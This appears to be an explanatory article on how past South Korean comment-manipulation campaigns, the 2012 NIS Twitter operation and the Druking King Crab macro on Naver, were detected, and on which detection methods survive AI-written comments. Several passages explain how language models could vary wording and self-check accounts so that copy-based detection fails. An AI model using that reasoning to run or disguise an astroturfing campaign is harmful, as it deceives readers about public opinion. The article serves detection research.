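# How past online comment manipulation was uncovered, and which detection methods still work when AI writes the comments

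## Comment manipulation and the traces it leaves

Astroturfing is a centrally organised campaign whose participants pose as ordinary people acting independently. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the campaign imitates a grassroots movement. Comment manipulation is astroturfing through comments, replies or the votes that rank them. Governments, political parties and lobbyists have run such campaigns for more than a decade. They first used paid staff and simple software, and now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write fluent comments in most major languages.

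Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2020), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, classify astroturfing as disinformation, but they say the deception is about who the participants are and the messages themselves may be completely true. Suppose one office writes a hundred comments complaining about a rise in bus fares. Each may state the new fare correctly, and plenty of residents may agree, but readers are still misled about how many people cared enough to write. Fact-checking cannot find a campaign whose comments are all accurate.

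Genuine movements also produce many similar messages, so they are harder to distinguish from astroturfing in practice than in theory. Keller and colleagues expect a real movement to start without a central organiser, so that its wording varies and it spreads in a cascade over a longer period, while people who follow instructions tend to start, stop and change topic together. They concede that the two overlap, because established organisations help real movements and sincere believers join astroturfing campaigns.

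Astroturfing also differs from the use of bots, which are accounts run by software. Many campaigns employ people who each operate several sockpuppets, accounts that look like independent people but share one controller. Some of these workers use macros, programs that automatically repeat a user's actions, such as logging in and clicking "like". Many bots also belong to no campaign. Keller and colleagues therefore consider bot detection the wrong tool for finding astroturfing and look instead for similar behaviour across a group of accounts. They expect this similarity to persist partly because hired workers cut corners.

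### How votes decide which comments people read

Comment sections on Naver, South Korea's main news portal, are worth manipulating because the top comments reach many readers. News outlets publish their articles directly on the site, and readers comment underneath and vote on each other's comments. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts Naver's news reach at 63% of Korean adults, although the Reuters Institute's *South Korea* profile describes news reading on portals as declining in every age group. In the dataset behind *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), the most-read Naver articles of each day from 2008 to 2020 drew an average of 324 comments each. Few people will scroll through that many, so the order of the comments determines which ones most readers see. *Identifying and Quantifying Coordinated Manipulation of Upvotes and Downvotes in Naver News* (Jeong,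 Kang and Moon, 2020) notes that the top-rated comments appear directly below the article, where a large audience reads them.

Kim and colleagues give the ranking rule as a like ratio:

like ratio = likes ÷ (likes + dislikes)

In January 2018, the leading Korean portal studied in *Disinformation Spillover* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) used an older rule, likes minus dislikes. The difference matters when reading old cases. In an invented example, comment A has broad support, while comment B has fewer votes and a slightly worse ratio until someone likes it from all 200 accounts they control.

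| | Likes | Dislikes | Like ratio | Likes minus dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 900 | 100 | 90.0% | 800 |
| Comment B, before | 170 | 30 | 85.0% | 140 |
| Comment B, after 200 extra likes | 370 | 30 | 92.5% | 340 |

B now ranks above A under the ratio rule but is still far behind under the subtraction rule. The same burst of votes can therefore reorder a page in one year and have no visible effect in another. Readers of the page see only a comment with 370 likes, so a researcher looking for traces of the burst has to know which rule applied at the time.

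The example also shows that comment manipulation doesn't require writing comments. Lee and colleagues examined an article from January 2018 that received 39,827 comments in 24 hours. The manipulators' accounts wrote none of them and only voted on real users' comments.

The blogger behind that operation, who used the screen name Druking, thought it was worth doing because, as he wrote on Facebook, the "Best Comment" on a Naver article represents public opinion (The Dissolve, *Druking portals and the possibility of opinion manipulation*). It is less certain that readers treat it that way. *Perceptions of Opinion Climate in Online Comments and Among the General Public* (Hyun, Jung and Seo, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of 1,315 Koreans. At the time, Naver's comments ran heavily against the president and those of its rival Daum ran in favour, with coders judging 89.5% of the popular Naver comments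 about the president and the administration negative, against 40.4% on Daum. People who often read Naver comments guessed that fewer Koreans approved of the president, and frequent Daum readers guessed that more did. But both links disappeared once the researchers controlled for each respondent's own opinion of the president. The average guess was 46.9% approval, close to the 47.5% in Gallup's polls.

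That is decent evidence against the stronger fears, but it is not conclusive, because if reading comments first changes a reader's own opinion, holding that opinion constant hides part of the effect. In any case, people have a motive to manipulate comments as long as they believe that top comments sway readers. In a 2018 survey that Hyun and colleagues cite, 51% of Koreans said that comments affect readers' opinions.

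Naver has gradually reduced the influence of votes. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Block Comments at the Bottom of Politics and Election Sections* (2026) reports that the company decided to remove comments from the bottom of politics and election articles until the local elections of 3 June 2026. It kept a separate page that gathers comments and sorts them only by newest first, so likes cannot move a comment up.

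### Four kinds of evidence

Investigators, journalists and researchers have exposed past campaigns with four kinds of evidence, which differ above all in who can get at them.

| Kind | What it consists of | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Text signals | Evidence in the wording itself: duplicated sentences, foreign-sounding grammar, machine style | Any reader |
| Coordination signals | Evidence in how accounts act together, such as posting the same thing in the same minute | Readers in part; researchers who collect data in bulk; the platform in full |
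| Platform records | IP addresses (the network addresses of users' connections), login times, device identifiers, click logs | The platform, and whoever it shares them with or a court orders it to give them to |
| Inside evidence | Documents, chats, seized devices, testimony from the people who ran the campaign | Investigators with a warrant, and anyone who receives a leak |

**Text signals** are easy to look for and often raise the first suspicion, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Two strangers can paste the same slogan, and an odd phrase may come from an immigrant or a bad typist. *Disproportionate Voices* searched 260 million Naver comments for bot-like repetition and found only a small subset of users with highly duplicated content. Heavy duplication therefore stands out on Naver, but a search for it will miss any campaign that varies its sentences.

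**Coordination signals** only appear when someone compares accounts. Ordinary readers can do a little of this. Since March 2020, as Jin-gyu Lee reported in *Naver to Fully Disclose News Comment History Starting from the 19th*, Naver has shown every commenter's full list of posted comments and the number of likes they received. Researchers can do much more with bulk data. Jeong and colleagues built a classifier that uses only the upvote and downvote counts in a thread. Manual inspection of partisan online communities had found a few hundred targeted articles. The classifier, applied to six years of comments on a leading Korean portal, flagged more than ten thousand threads as highly likely to have been manipulated.

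Vote totals don't show which accounts voted. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to trace distorted totals to accounts. For each place where people vote or rate, the method compares the spread of outcomes with a reference spread and subtracts the gap that chance alone would produce in a sample of that size. The resulting scores are fixed before anyone looks at identities. The method then uses participation logs to add up, for each account, the scores of all the places where it took part. An account that repeatedly takes part where the totals look distorted gets a high score, even if each of its votes looks ordinary. The method depends on accounts being reused, and it needs logs of who took part, which for votes usually requires the platform's cooperation.

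The second limit is that real people also coordinate their votes, and no amount of voting data removes this problem. In Korea, groups direct their members to a particular article to push comments up or down, a practice that The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Implement Measures Against News Comment Manipulation from April 29* calls "targeted mobilization". Since April 2025 Naver has flagged articles where the likes or dislikes on a comment suddenly surge, and it lets the publisher change the sorting order. Such a surge could come from one person using a macro or from several thousand annoyed supporters of a party, and only the first is clearly astroturfing.

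Platforms can often tell those two apart from their own records. A case from October 2026 involved an innocent anomaly and a suspicious one, both of which would have looked like inflated numbers from outside. Naver traced some duplicate film reviews and double-counted likes and dislikes to errors in a service redesign, and corrected the figures. Its internal analysis also found abnormal traffic on the reviews of certain films, which it asked the police to investigate, according to Jung Yu-rim's iNews24 report on that month's parliamentary audit (2026).

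Outsiders see such records when a company chooses to share them. Lee and colleagues received more than 108 million log entries through a partnership with the portal. *Fake thumbs in play*, a study of a proven Korean case, also uses the click logs of 1,389 fake accounts and 45,769 general users. Platforms sometimes publish part of this data. Naver, for example, labels comments with a region marker derived from the IP address, and Kim and colleagues use this marker as a clue to foreign origin.

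Identity checks are weaker evidence than they sound. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver "Overseas Comment Contribution Minimal"* reported Naver's 2020 statement that more than 96% of its news commenters had verified identities. Verification shows that a real person stood behind an account when it passed the check, but someone else may be using it now. Druking's team got past a phone-verification rule by obtaining thousands of legitimately created accounts.

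**Inside evidence** is the hardest kind to get and usually the only kind that shows who gave the orders. Logs can link 500 accounts to one office, but they rarely show who paid for the office or whether the staff acted on instructions. Keller and colleagues could study the South Korean spy agency's 2012 Twitter campaign because court proceedings had made public the list of accounts involved and the testimony of agents who ran them.

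### Knowing whether a detection is right

That court list is an example of ground truth, meaning a list of accounts or posts known from independent evidence to belong to a campaign. Without one, a researcher can show that some accounts behave strangely but cannot check whether they were part of a campaign. The strength of ground truth varies. The Twitter list contained 1,008 accounts and came from a trial, and Lee and colleagues relied on law enforcement documents. Kim and colleagues started from 70 accounts that a Korean research body, the Institute for National Security Strategy, had identified as foreign actors, and they describe the much larger set that their own model then flagged only as "suspected". All such lists are biased because they include only campaigns that somebody caught. A detector that does well on them has been shown to work only on operators who were careless or unlucky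 enough to be discovered.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that really are what the detector says they are. People often confuse the two, but where campaign comments are rare, a detector with a low false positive rate can still have poor precision, because the genuine comments it wrongly flags can outnumber the campaign comments it catches. The same two measures apply to a machine-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Even a perfect machine-text detector could not show whether a comment was part of a campaign, because people also use chatbots for their own comments, such as a pensioner who asks one to tidy up an angry comment.

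Some of the evidence that exposed campaigns before chatbots became common might not exist if a language model had written the comments. Duplicated sentences and clumsy grammar seem least likely to appear, because a model can phrase the same point differently each time in good Korean. South Korea's AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires labels on the output of generative AI, as the Reuters Institute notes, but people who hide their identity are unlikely to label their comments. Bursts of likes are unaffected because they contain no text, and the accounts still have to log in from somewhere.

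Evidence of manipulation can also exist without anyone looking for it. Police do not request login records, and companies do not search them, until something raises suspicion. If the suspicion came from an odd phrase or a repeated sentence that a reader noticed, a better-written campaign could leave the same records without anyone having a reason to check them.

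## The South Korean spy agency's Twitter campaign of 2012

South Korea's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service (NIS), ran a Twitter campaign before the 2012 presidential election. The public learned of it through a visit to an office rather than through anything on Twitter. As Keller and colleagues recount, on 11 December 2012, eight days before the vote, a member of parliament for the main opposition party found an NIS agent in an off-site office used for the campaign and called the police. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted more than 180 files, but she could not erase everything, and she handed over two computers to end the police watch. According to Keller and colleagues, the decisive find on those computers was a series of emails between other agents, which listed Twitter accounts, their passwords, instructions, and the name or initials of the agent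 in charge of each account.

The campaign favoured Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate, over her liberal rival Moon Jae-in. According to VICE News' *South Korean Spy Chief Jailed Over 2012 Election Smear Campaign*, agents called Park "the only answer" to North Korean threats and mocked Moon as "an ex-convict" because he had been arrested at a protest against the military dictatorship in the 1970s. Park won by 3.5 percentage points. The NIS denied trying to discredit politicians and described the posts as legitimate psychological warfare against pro-North Korean content.

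Newstapa, a South Korean investigative newsroom, reported in 2013 that it had found at least 660 accounts that had posted or retweeted 280,000 messages. Keller and colleagues point out that the report used no ground truth. Its total is close to the 716 accounts that later came up in court, but that doesn't prove the two lists overlap.

### The evidence in court

In June 2013, prosecutors charged Won Sei-hoon, who had led the NIS from 2009 to 2013. The case took 58 months. According to *Lesson from the ruling*, a 2018 Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, the central questions were whether the agents' posts amounted to intervention in an election and whether Won had ordered them.

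In 2014 the district court convicted Won of breaking the law that keeps the NIS out of domestic politics, but acquitted him of breaking election law because the judges found that his orders were not intended to influence the election. The Korea Herald reported that he was sentenced to two and a half years, suspended for four. In February 2015 the Seoul High Court convicted him under both laws and sentenced him to three years in prison. VICE News reported that the campaign used 716 Twitter accounts and allegedly posted 270,000 messages on bulletin boards and social media. Judge Kim Sang-hwan said the agency had spread opinions on election issues "while pretending to be ordinary citizens", which closely fits the usual definition of astroturfing.

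Prosecutors found some of the accounts on the court's list in the agents' emails and others through TweetDeck, a program that lets one person run several Twitter accounts from a single screen. The court ruled that the NIS controlled any account linked there, so the case for an account found only through TweetDeck depended on the evidence for the accounts it was linked to. The judge refused to let prosecutors use tweets from another 400 accounts that they strongly suspected. The figure of 1,008 often given for the case counts account names, which belong to 716 different accounts.

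On 16 July 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the key files and ordered a new trial. The files contained work-related writings and hundreds of Twitter accounts, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fox News (2015). The court rejected them on hearsay grounds, which matter in any case where investigators find a list of accounts.

Korean criminal law excludes hearsay in principle. The Supreme Court of Korea (2019) set out the rule in a later case, Park's bribery trial. A document is hearsay if a party uses it to prove that its contents are true, but not if the only point at issue is that somebody made the statement. Suppose a file contains the line "account K, password 1234, handled by Choi". A prosecutor who uses it to show that Choi ran account K is asking the court to trust whoever typed the line, and the defence cannot cross-examine a file. Under the same ruling, the prosecutor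 cannot introduce the file merely to show that the line exists and then ask the court to infer from it that Choi ran the account.

The law allows exceptions. A court can accept some documents if the author is willing to confirm in court that they are genuine. It also accepts routine records automatically, and the Supreme Court's examples are business ledgers, ships' logs, medical charts and cash books. People make these entries one after another as they work, without a trial in mind, so they have little reason to lie, and questioning them would add almost nothing. The same article of the Criminal Procedure Act also admits other documents written in especially trustworthy circumstances. The 2019 judges cited the NIS ruling to show that this last category is narrow, because the circumstances must be so reliable that cross-examination is unnecessary. In Park's case, a presidential aide's work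 notebook failed the test because he had written down his experiences for his own convenience.

The NIS files seem to have failed for similar reasons. The judges noted that investigators found no similar files in other agents' email accounts, and that the files also contained personal information. They therefore looked more like one person's notes than a log that every agent kept in the same form. Login records from a platform should meet this test more easily, because a server records every login automatically. But Keller and colleagues mention no Twitter login records in their account of the evidence, and the agents had used internet cafés to hide their IP addresses.

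In the second trial, the Seoul High Court gave Won a harsher sentence of four years in prison on 30 August 2017, according to Agence France-Presse's *South Korea’s former spy chief jailed for election meddling* (South China Morning Post, 2017). Moon had become president that May, and the NIS had changed its account. Its in-house investigators admitted that the agency had run up to 30 teams for more than two years before the 2012 elections, including hired civilians who posted on portals as well as Twitter, according to the Taipei Times. Park's former party called the inquiry politically motivated.

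In April 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Won's four-year prison sentence, with 11 of 13 justices agreeing that he had broken both laws. He also received a four-year suspension of qualifications, which bars a person from public office, according to Asia Economy's *'Comment Army·Political Manipulation' Won Se-hoon... Supreme Court Final Verdict Today*. The Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial credits the agency's internal documents with persuading the justices, so evidence from inside the agency still decided the case after the court had thrown out the files behind the first prison sentence. The figure of 716 accounts, however, comes from an earlier judgment that the Supreme Court set aside.

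Prosecutors separately indicted Won nine times within a year, starting in December 2017. The charges included running a squad of hired civilian commenters and misusing the agency's budget, according to Asia Economy's *'Political Manipulation' Won Se-hoon Sentenced to 7 Years in Appeal Trial*. The Supreme Court partly overturned the seven-year sentence he received on appeal, and the retrial court raised it to nine years in September 2021, according to Kim's *'Political Manipulation' Won Se-hoon Sentenced to 9 Years Imprisonment*.

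### What the account list made visible

Keller and colleagues treated the published list as ground truth, although the Supreme Court had refused in July 2015 to accept files of this kind as proof. A court has to decide whether it can use a document against a defendant, but a researcher only needs the list to be mostly right, which can be checked against the accounts' own behaviour.

The NIS hurriedly shut down its accounts after the discovery. Researchers could still study this behaviour only because another group, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had been storing a 10% stream of all tweets as they appeared. For June to December 2012, the archive held 75 million tweets from accounts set to Korean. Of the accounts on the court's list, 702 appeared in it, with about 195,000 tweets.

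The NIS accounts tweeted mostly during office hours and much less at weekends, while other Korean users were busiest after work and on Saturdays and Sundays. After 11 December the NIS accounts suddenly went quiet, while other users tweeted more because the election was near. According to court records, the accounts followed office hours because the agents attended daily meetings, received their tasks and then left for the internet cafés.

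In *How to Manipulate Social Media*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2017) sorted the accounts by activity and wording and found three groups, including one that mostly retweeted and one that posted news articles with a link. The groups corresponded to several of the agents in the court documents. Their 2020 article drew three networks, each based on a different way accounts can push the same message.

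Almost half of the NIS tweets (48%) were retweets, many of them from other NIS accounts. Several agents had one or two main accounts that their other accounts repeatedly retweeted, and a few retweeted a colleague's account.

Two accounts co-tweet when they post the same text within one minute of each other. Keller and colleagues ignored web links and excluded retweets. About 45,000 of the roughly 100,000 original NIS tweets in the sample also appeared on another NIS account. More than half of the identical tweets appeared in the same second, which is what a program such as TweetDeck would produce. Other agents seem to have pasted the text into one account after another. More than 85% of the identical tweets appeared within a minute of each other and almost 99% within ten hours, and Keller and colleagues got similar results with other time windows.

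Two accounts co-retweet when they both retweet the same message. This is weaker evidence, because two strangers who follow the same politician may do it by accident. The agents' co-retweets were also more spread out in time, with only 20% falling within a minute. Keller and colleagues still counted only co-retweets within a minute, and looked for accounts that made them repeatedly. Nearly every NIS agent and account did.

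An invented example shows how a co-tweet network works. Seven accounts post the following texts:

| Text | Who posted it, and when |
|---|---|
| 1 | A 10:02:05, B 10:02:05, C 10:02:40 |
| 2 | A 14:30:10, B 14:30:10, C 14:30:55, E 15:10:00 |
| 3 | C 16:10:00, D 16:10:20 |
| 4 | C 16:45:00, D 16:45:30 |
| 5 | D 18:00:00, E 18:00:40 |
| 6 and 7, both "please follow me back" | F and G, a few seconds apart each time |

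Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts for every text they both posted within 60 seconds of each other. Two lines join each pair among A, B and C, for texts 1 and 2. Two lines also join C and D, for texts 3 and 4. E copied text 2 forty minutes late, too late to count, and shares only text 5 with D. Two lines join F and G.

Keller and colleagues then drop every pair that co-tweeted only once, which removes E. Two clusters remain, {A, B, C, D} and {F, G}. If the court's list names only A, B, C and D become suspects because they share its cluster. Neither F nor G is on the list, so a person reads their tweets, sees requests for followers and rules out both accounts.

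D never posted the same text as A and is a suspect only because of its link to C. If C were a commercial bot that copied slogans from everywhere, D might have nothing to do with the campaign. One wrong link can therefore add a whole group of accounts to the list of suspects.

The 10% sample has the opposite effect, because it hides small groups. If the sampling was random and two accounts posted the same text, the archive would contain both copies only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If 20 accounts posted it, the chance of finding at least two copies rises to about 61%. The true number of co-tweets must have been far higher than 45,000, and a careful agent with three accounts would hardly have appeared in the network.

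### Accounts that the court had not listed

Because the judge had refused the 400 extra accounts, Keller and colleagues suspected that the list was incomplete and used all three networks to look for more.

The retweet test flagged any account that mostly retweeted NIS accounts, meaning more than half of its retweets were of their posts. Flagged accounts were added to the list of NIS accounts, and the test was repeated until it found no new ones. For example, if 6 of account X's 10 retweets are of known NIS accounts, X is flagged. If account Y also has 10 retweets, 4 of known accounts and 2 of X, it is flagged in the second round, once X is on the list. This method found 204 accounts. The high threshold matters because real supporters also retweet propaganda they like. Flagging everyone who ever retweeted an NIS account would make the campaign look bigger than it was and hide any success it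 had with real people.

The co-tweet network of the whole Korean archive contained 2,001 accounts. Its largest cluster had 730 accounts, of which 68 were on the court's list, and the other 662 became suspects. The second-largest cluster had 67 accounts, all known NIS accounts. The remaining clusters consisted of bots posting about unrelated topics or people posting stock phrases. The co-retweet network produced 440 suspects.

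The three groups overlap, and together they contain the 834 different accounts that the method identified. Some had changed their names, so they correspond to 861 account names. The article's introduction instead gives the number of additional suspects as 921, with no explanation in the main text.

Several patterns suggest that the suspected accounts were also run by the NIS. Like the known NIS accounts, they posted mainly during office hours on weekdays. Twitter numbered new accounts in ascending order, and the numbers indicate that both groups were created in clusters, often in the same periods. This fits agents' testimony that they created about 20 or more accounts at a time. The two groups also used similar words. Keller and colleagues ranked each group's most frequent words and compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical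 ones. For the top 50 words, the correlation was 0.61 between the known and suspected accounts and −0.45 between the known accounts and regular users. Mentions of North Korea rose sharply before the election only among the known and suspected accounts. The similar wording is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because most of the suspected accounts were identified because they posted the same texts as an account in the cluster.

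The best check is what happened to the accounts afterwards, because the method did not use it. NIS accounts should have disappeared.

| Group | Accounts | Still active | Deactivated by the user | Suspended by Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Korean accounts | 5,000 | 40.1% | 37.5% | 3.5% |
| Known NIS accounts | 702 | 0.5% | 96.5% | 2.0% |
| Retweet suspects | 204 | 0.9% | 84.3% | 11.8% |
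| Co-tweet suspects | 662 | 7.7% | 64.5% | 17.9% |
| Co-retweet suspects | 440 | 7.9% | 72.9% | 6.8% |

Far fewer suspects than ordinary users were still active, so the method clearly found something. It probably also made a fair number of mistakes. Suppose that the co-tweet suspects are a mixture of NIS accounts, which behave like the known ones, and ordinary accounts, which behave like the random sample. The share of ordinary accounts can then be worked out from the survival rates:

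(7.7 − 0.5) ÷ (40.1 − 0.5) ≈ 18%

The same calculation with the deactivation rates gives a less flattering answer:

(96.5 − 64.5) ÷ (96.5 − 37.5) ≈ 54%

Neither number is reliable, because commercial bots, which Twitter often suspends, would distort both, and some agents may have abandoned their accounts instead of deleting them. Still, a precision between a half and four fifths is high enough to show that the campaign was bigger than the court's list, but much too low to justify accusing the owner of any particular account. The retweet method looks much more precise but finds fewer accounts.

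The agency admitted to having up to 30 teams, so the full list is probably longer for that reason too. The method may have missed some teams because it finds suspects through their connections to known accounts. It would not find a team of hired civilians who wrote their own texts and shared nothing with the agents on the list.

### How far the campaign reached

Keller and colleagues found that the campaign, despite its size, had little influence on Twitter. The known accounts had 1,837 followers on average, against 431 for regular users, but most had around 1,800, probably because they all followed one another. They received an average of 6.7 mentions, against 25.2 for regular users. They averaged 69 retweets, against 7.9 for regular users, but about 40% of those came from other NIS accounts, and opinion leaders averaged 8,400 retweets. Known and suspected accounts together wrote just over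 1% of the original Korean tweets in the archive, and regular users did not take up the agency's favourite keywords while the campaign was running.

Scaled up from the 10% sample, that 1% is more than 7 million original tweets. By this estimate, about 1 million came from known accounts and the rest from suspected ones, so the total depends on how accurately the suspects were identified.

The finding on influence is more reliable, since the campaign's share of all retweets was negligible whether or not the suspected accounts are counted. But retweets and mentions only capture people who reacted, so the data would miss a reader who saw the attacks on Moon and thought a little less of him without responding. Keller and colleagues say they cannot evaluate the campaign's effect on the election, only that its small presence on Twitter gives no reason to assume a substantial one. Their data also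 exclude the agency's posts on portals and bulletin boards.

### Why the agents cut corners

The spy agency had native speakers and a full-time staff, yet it pasted the same sentence into twenty accounts. Keller and colleagues explain this with principal-agent theory, a branch of economics about people who hire others to do work they cannot fully observe. The principal wants the work done well, but the agent, the hired worker, mostly wants the pay and does just enough to satisfy whatever the principal can check.

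The NIS records fit this closely. Agents reported to their chief how many tweets they had sent, how many followers they had gained and how many tweets by right-wing opinion leaders they had retweeted. They also handed over their account names and passwords so that the chief could look at the accounts. These totals were easy to check, but it is much harder to judge whether an account seems like a believable person. Nobody seems to have rewarded agents for that, so an agent with a quota and dozens of accounts would copy and paste.

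Supervision leaves a pattern of its own. If managers put the workers on a schedule to stop them slacking, the tweets appear in office hours. Disguise has drawbacks too. Spreading messages out means sending fewer in the same period, rewording them takes time, and padding the accounts with harmless chatter may drown out the message. Keller and colleagues conclude that such patterns should be "near universal", since every bureaucracy has to deal with slacking. That is a broad claim to base mainly on one campaign that got caught, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to Korea or to spies.

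Detecting a campaign through copied messages depends on the workers being people. A language model can reword a message hundreds of times at almost no cost, and boredom doesn't affect it. Supervision gets easier too, because a second model could read every post and judge whether the accounts sound like different people, which no chief officer at the NIS had time to do. A co-tweet network built on exact copies would then have very few links.

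Part of this argument still holds when AI writes the comments. Somebody still has to set the model up, and that person may have a boss who counts posts and may stop at the first version that works. An election campaign still has a deadline, so the accounts have to raise the same subjects in the same weeks. Keller and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an army of bots might look coordinated even if each one imitated a human perfectly, because one person ultimately controls them all. Researchers have since begun to test the idea on simulated campaigns of AI accounts. Amplification should be the hardest part to disguise, because a retweet has no wording to vary. The same was true of the mass clicks made by King Crab, the program behind the later Druking case on Naver.

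### The military's comment operations

Like the NIS, the Defense Security Command, the military's counterintelligence body, ran its own online manipulation campaign under President Lee Myung-bak, Park's predecessor. Its staff posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter, defended the president and the government, and produced web magazines that looked like the work of private organisations.

The courts took a long time to settle whether ordering soldiers to post the tweets was a crime against those soldiers. Abuse of authority, the charge against the command's former chief, requires that an official make another person do something that the person has no legal duty to do. The appeals court accepted that the orders were unlawful but acquitted him on the Twitter operation, because it saw the soldiers as merely assisting with his own duties. The Supreme Court of Korea (2021) disagreed and sent the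 case back. Its judges said the soldiers had opened the accounts themselves and had used discretion in choosing what to retweet, so they had a role of their own, and the orders made them act against it. The judges also treated the whole operation as one continuing offence that lasted until about 4 January 2013, so it fell within the seven-year limit when prosecutors filed charges in June 2018.

According to the same judgment, the command also sent requests for cooperation to identify the people behind accounts that criticised the president. An officer feared that an internet portal might balk if a single unit asked about many accounts, and so spread the requests over five units. The last request went out on 14 April 2011. IP addresses and login data can expose a covert campaign, but here the campaign's managers sought platform records to identify ordinary critics.

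In January 2026 the Supreme Court also upheld the convictions of two former presidential secretaries for new media, who had conspired with the command's chief between July 2011 and February 2013. As Lee (2026) reported in *Supreme Court upholds conviction of Blue House staff*, one had received a year in prison, suspended for two years, and the other a year and a half, suspended for three. The command had sent the secretaries' office transcripts and summaries of the podcast "Naneun Ggomsuda". The convictions extended responsibility from the soldiers' commander to the president's staff, which no analysis of tweets could have shown.

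In a third case, prosecutors accused Kim Kwan-jin, a former defence minister, of ordering the military's Cyber Command to manipulate public opinion, and the Supreme Court sent his case back for retrial in October 2022, according to Daum's *Supreme Court Finds Kim Tae-hyo, the Incumbent First Deputy Director*.

The reasoning in the 2021 ruling does not fit AI-run operations well. If software had opened the accounts and chosen the retweets, fewer soldiers could have been forced to act against their duty, and fewer could have testified.

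If a language model had written every tweet in the NIS campaign, the emails with passwords and handlers' names could still have existed, and the accounts could still have suddenly gone silent after 11 December. But the 45,000 copied tweets that the co-tweet network depends on probably would not have existed.

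## The King Crab click program on Naver, 2016–2018

Four years after the NIS closed its Twitter accounts, supporters of Moon Jae-in, the candidate it had attacked, were manipulating comment rankings to make him president. Their leader, Kim Dong-won, blogged as Druking and ran a membership society called the Economic Co-Prosperity Group from an office in the city of Paju. From late 2016 the group used King Crab, a macro built for the purpose, to add likes and dislikes to comments on Naver and its rival Daum. Naver's records were central to the case, whereas Twitter's had played no visible part in the NIS trials. Courts sent Druking to prison, and later also Kim Kyoung-soo, a close ally of Moon who had become governor of South Gyeongsang Province.

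### What the program did

King Crab voted on comments that people had written. The program made many accounts click "like" on comments the group wanted readers to see and "dislike" on those it wanted to push down, and Naver's ranking moved the comments up or down accordingly.

The program still needed a lot of human help. Asia Economy's *7 Key Members of Gyeonggomo Involved in 'Druking Manipulation' Fined* describes a society with seven ranks, from "Nobi", an old word for a serf, up to "Universe", which determined the group chats each member could read. Druking's younger brother managed the organisation and funded it by making and selling soap. Members handed over SIM cards registered to themselves and their relatives so the group could switch between accounts. Some also pressed the like and dislike buttons by hand. A SIM card in a real person's name helps an account pass an identity check,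 but it also lets investigators trace the account to that person. In 2023 a Seoul court fined seven members between 1.5 and 3 million won each.

Prosecutors charged the governor with conspiring to send about 88.4 million click signals to roughly 1,188,000 comments between December 2016 and April 2018, according to Bae's *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo... Supreme Court Verdict on the 21st*.

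Most of those clicks probably came after the election they were supposed to influence. According to the special prosecutor, the program handled 1,154 "cases" when it started in December 2016 and 7.48 million by May 2017, the month Moon won (Kim Jung-mi, 2018, *Druking's opinion rigging ultimately designed to sway 2017 presidential vote*). The cases must be clicks, because 7.48 million is several times the number of comments in the whole indictment. The figure could be a running total or cover May alone. If it is a running total, about 81 million of the 88.4 million clicks came later. If it covers only May, and no earlier month was busier, then January to May contained at most 5 × 7.48 = 37.4 million clicks, which leaves at least 51 million for the next eleven months. Prosecutors explained the later clicks by alleging that the governor wanted the operation to continue until the local elections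 of June 2018.

### How the ruling party exposed its own supporters

The first suspicions rested on a stray phrase in the comments and a guess about who was behind them. In December 2017 Kim Eo-jun, a pro-government broadcaster, claimed on his radio show and podcast that squads acting on orders from above had posted all the comments attacking Moon's government on the portals. He pointed to comments containing the phrase "option open", which he took to be a leftover from mass copying. Na's *'Own Goal Controversy' Kim Eo-jun, "I Trust Kim Kyung-soo"* traces how the theory spread through online communities until somebody filed a petition for an investigation on the presidential office's website on 8 January 2018.

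Leftover text like this is weak evidence, because ordinary readers also copy comments they like. It doesn't show whether anyone ordered the comments, and the broadcaster was wrong about which side was behind the manipulation.

Suspicion grew when South Korea's plan to field a joint women's ice hockey team with North Korea at the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics drew angry comments. Choo Mi-ae, leader of the ruling Democratic Party, accused Naver of neglecting fake news. According to Cho's *The Druking Comment Manipulation Case... Investigation Triggered by Inter-Korean Unified Team Issue*, that criticism prompted Naver to go to the police. On 19 January the company said that a program, rather than people, seemed to be at work.

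Police searched the Paju office and arrested members of the group, who turned out to support the party that had complained. The critic Jin Joong-kwon later said that the broadcaster's conspiracy theory had come true, except that reality was "the inverse of his imagination".

The group had spent a year promoting Moon, and it most likely began pushing comments against his government because of a dispute over a job. Druking wanted a diplomatic post for a lawyer close to him. According to the charges set out in the 2021 judgment of the Supreme Court of Korea, Kim Kyoung-soo, then a member of parliament, rejected the request for the consulate in Osaka and offered Sendai instead, through an aide on 28 December 2017 and in person on about 2 January. The burst of clicks that police examined most closely came about two weeks later. Kim's lawyer told the appeals court that the group resented Kim because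 its request had failed, as Cho reported in *Kim Kyung-soo Case Court Battle*.

The party's complaint was therefore the main reason the manipulation was detected, even though it did not identify anyone correctly. Choo had the power to make Naver check its records, which were useful evidence regardless of whose theory was right. If the group had kept to comments that pleased the government, the ruling party would have had no reason to complain.

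### What Naver could see

Readers saw a comment and its totals of likes and dislikes, while Naver could also see which account made each click and when. *Police uncover more online comment manipulation* (Kang, 2018) reports police figures for two days in January 2018 that show how much difference this extra information makes. The last column gives the charge against the governor for comparison.

| | 17–18 January 2018 | December 2016 to April 2018 |
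|---|---|---|
| Clicks | about 2.1 million | about 88.4 million |
| Comments that received them | about 20,000 | about 1,188,000 |
| Average clicks per comment | 105 | 74 |
| Accounts | 2,290 | – |
| Average clicks per account | 917 | – |

The program added an average of 105 votes to each manipulated comment on the 675 articles affected in January. That number is plausible for a busy article and equals less than 5% of the number of accounts the group had available. A few comments may have received far more votes, but most may not have looked suspicious.

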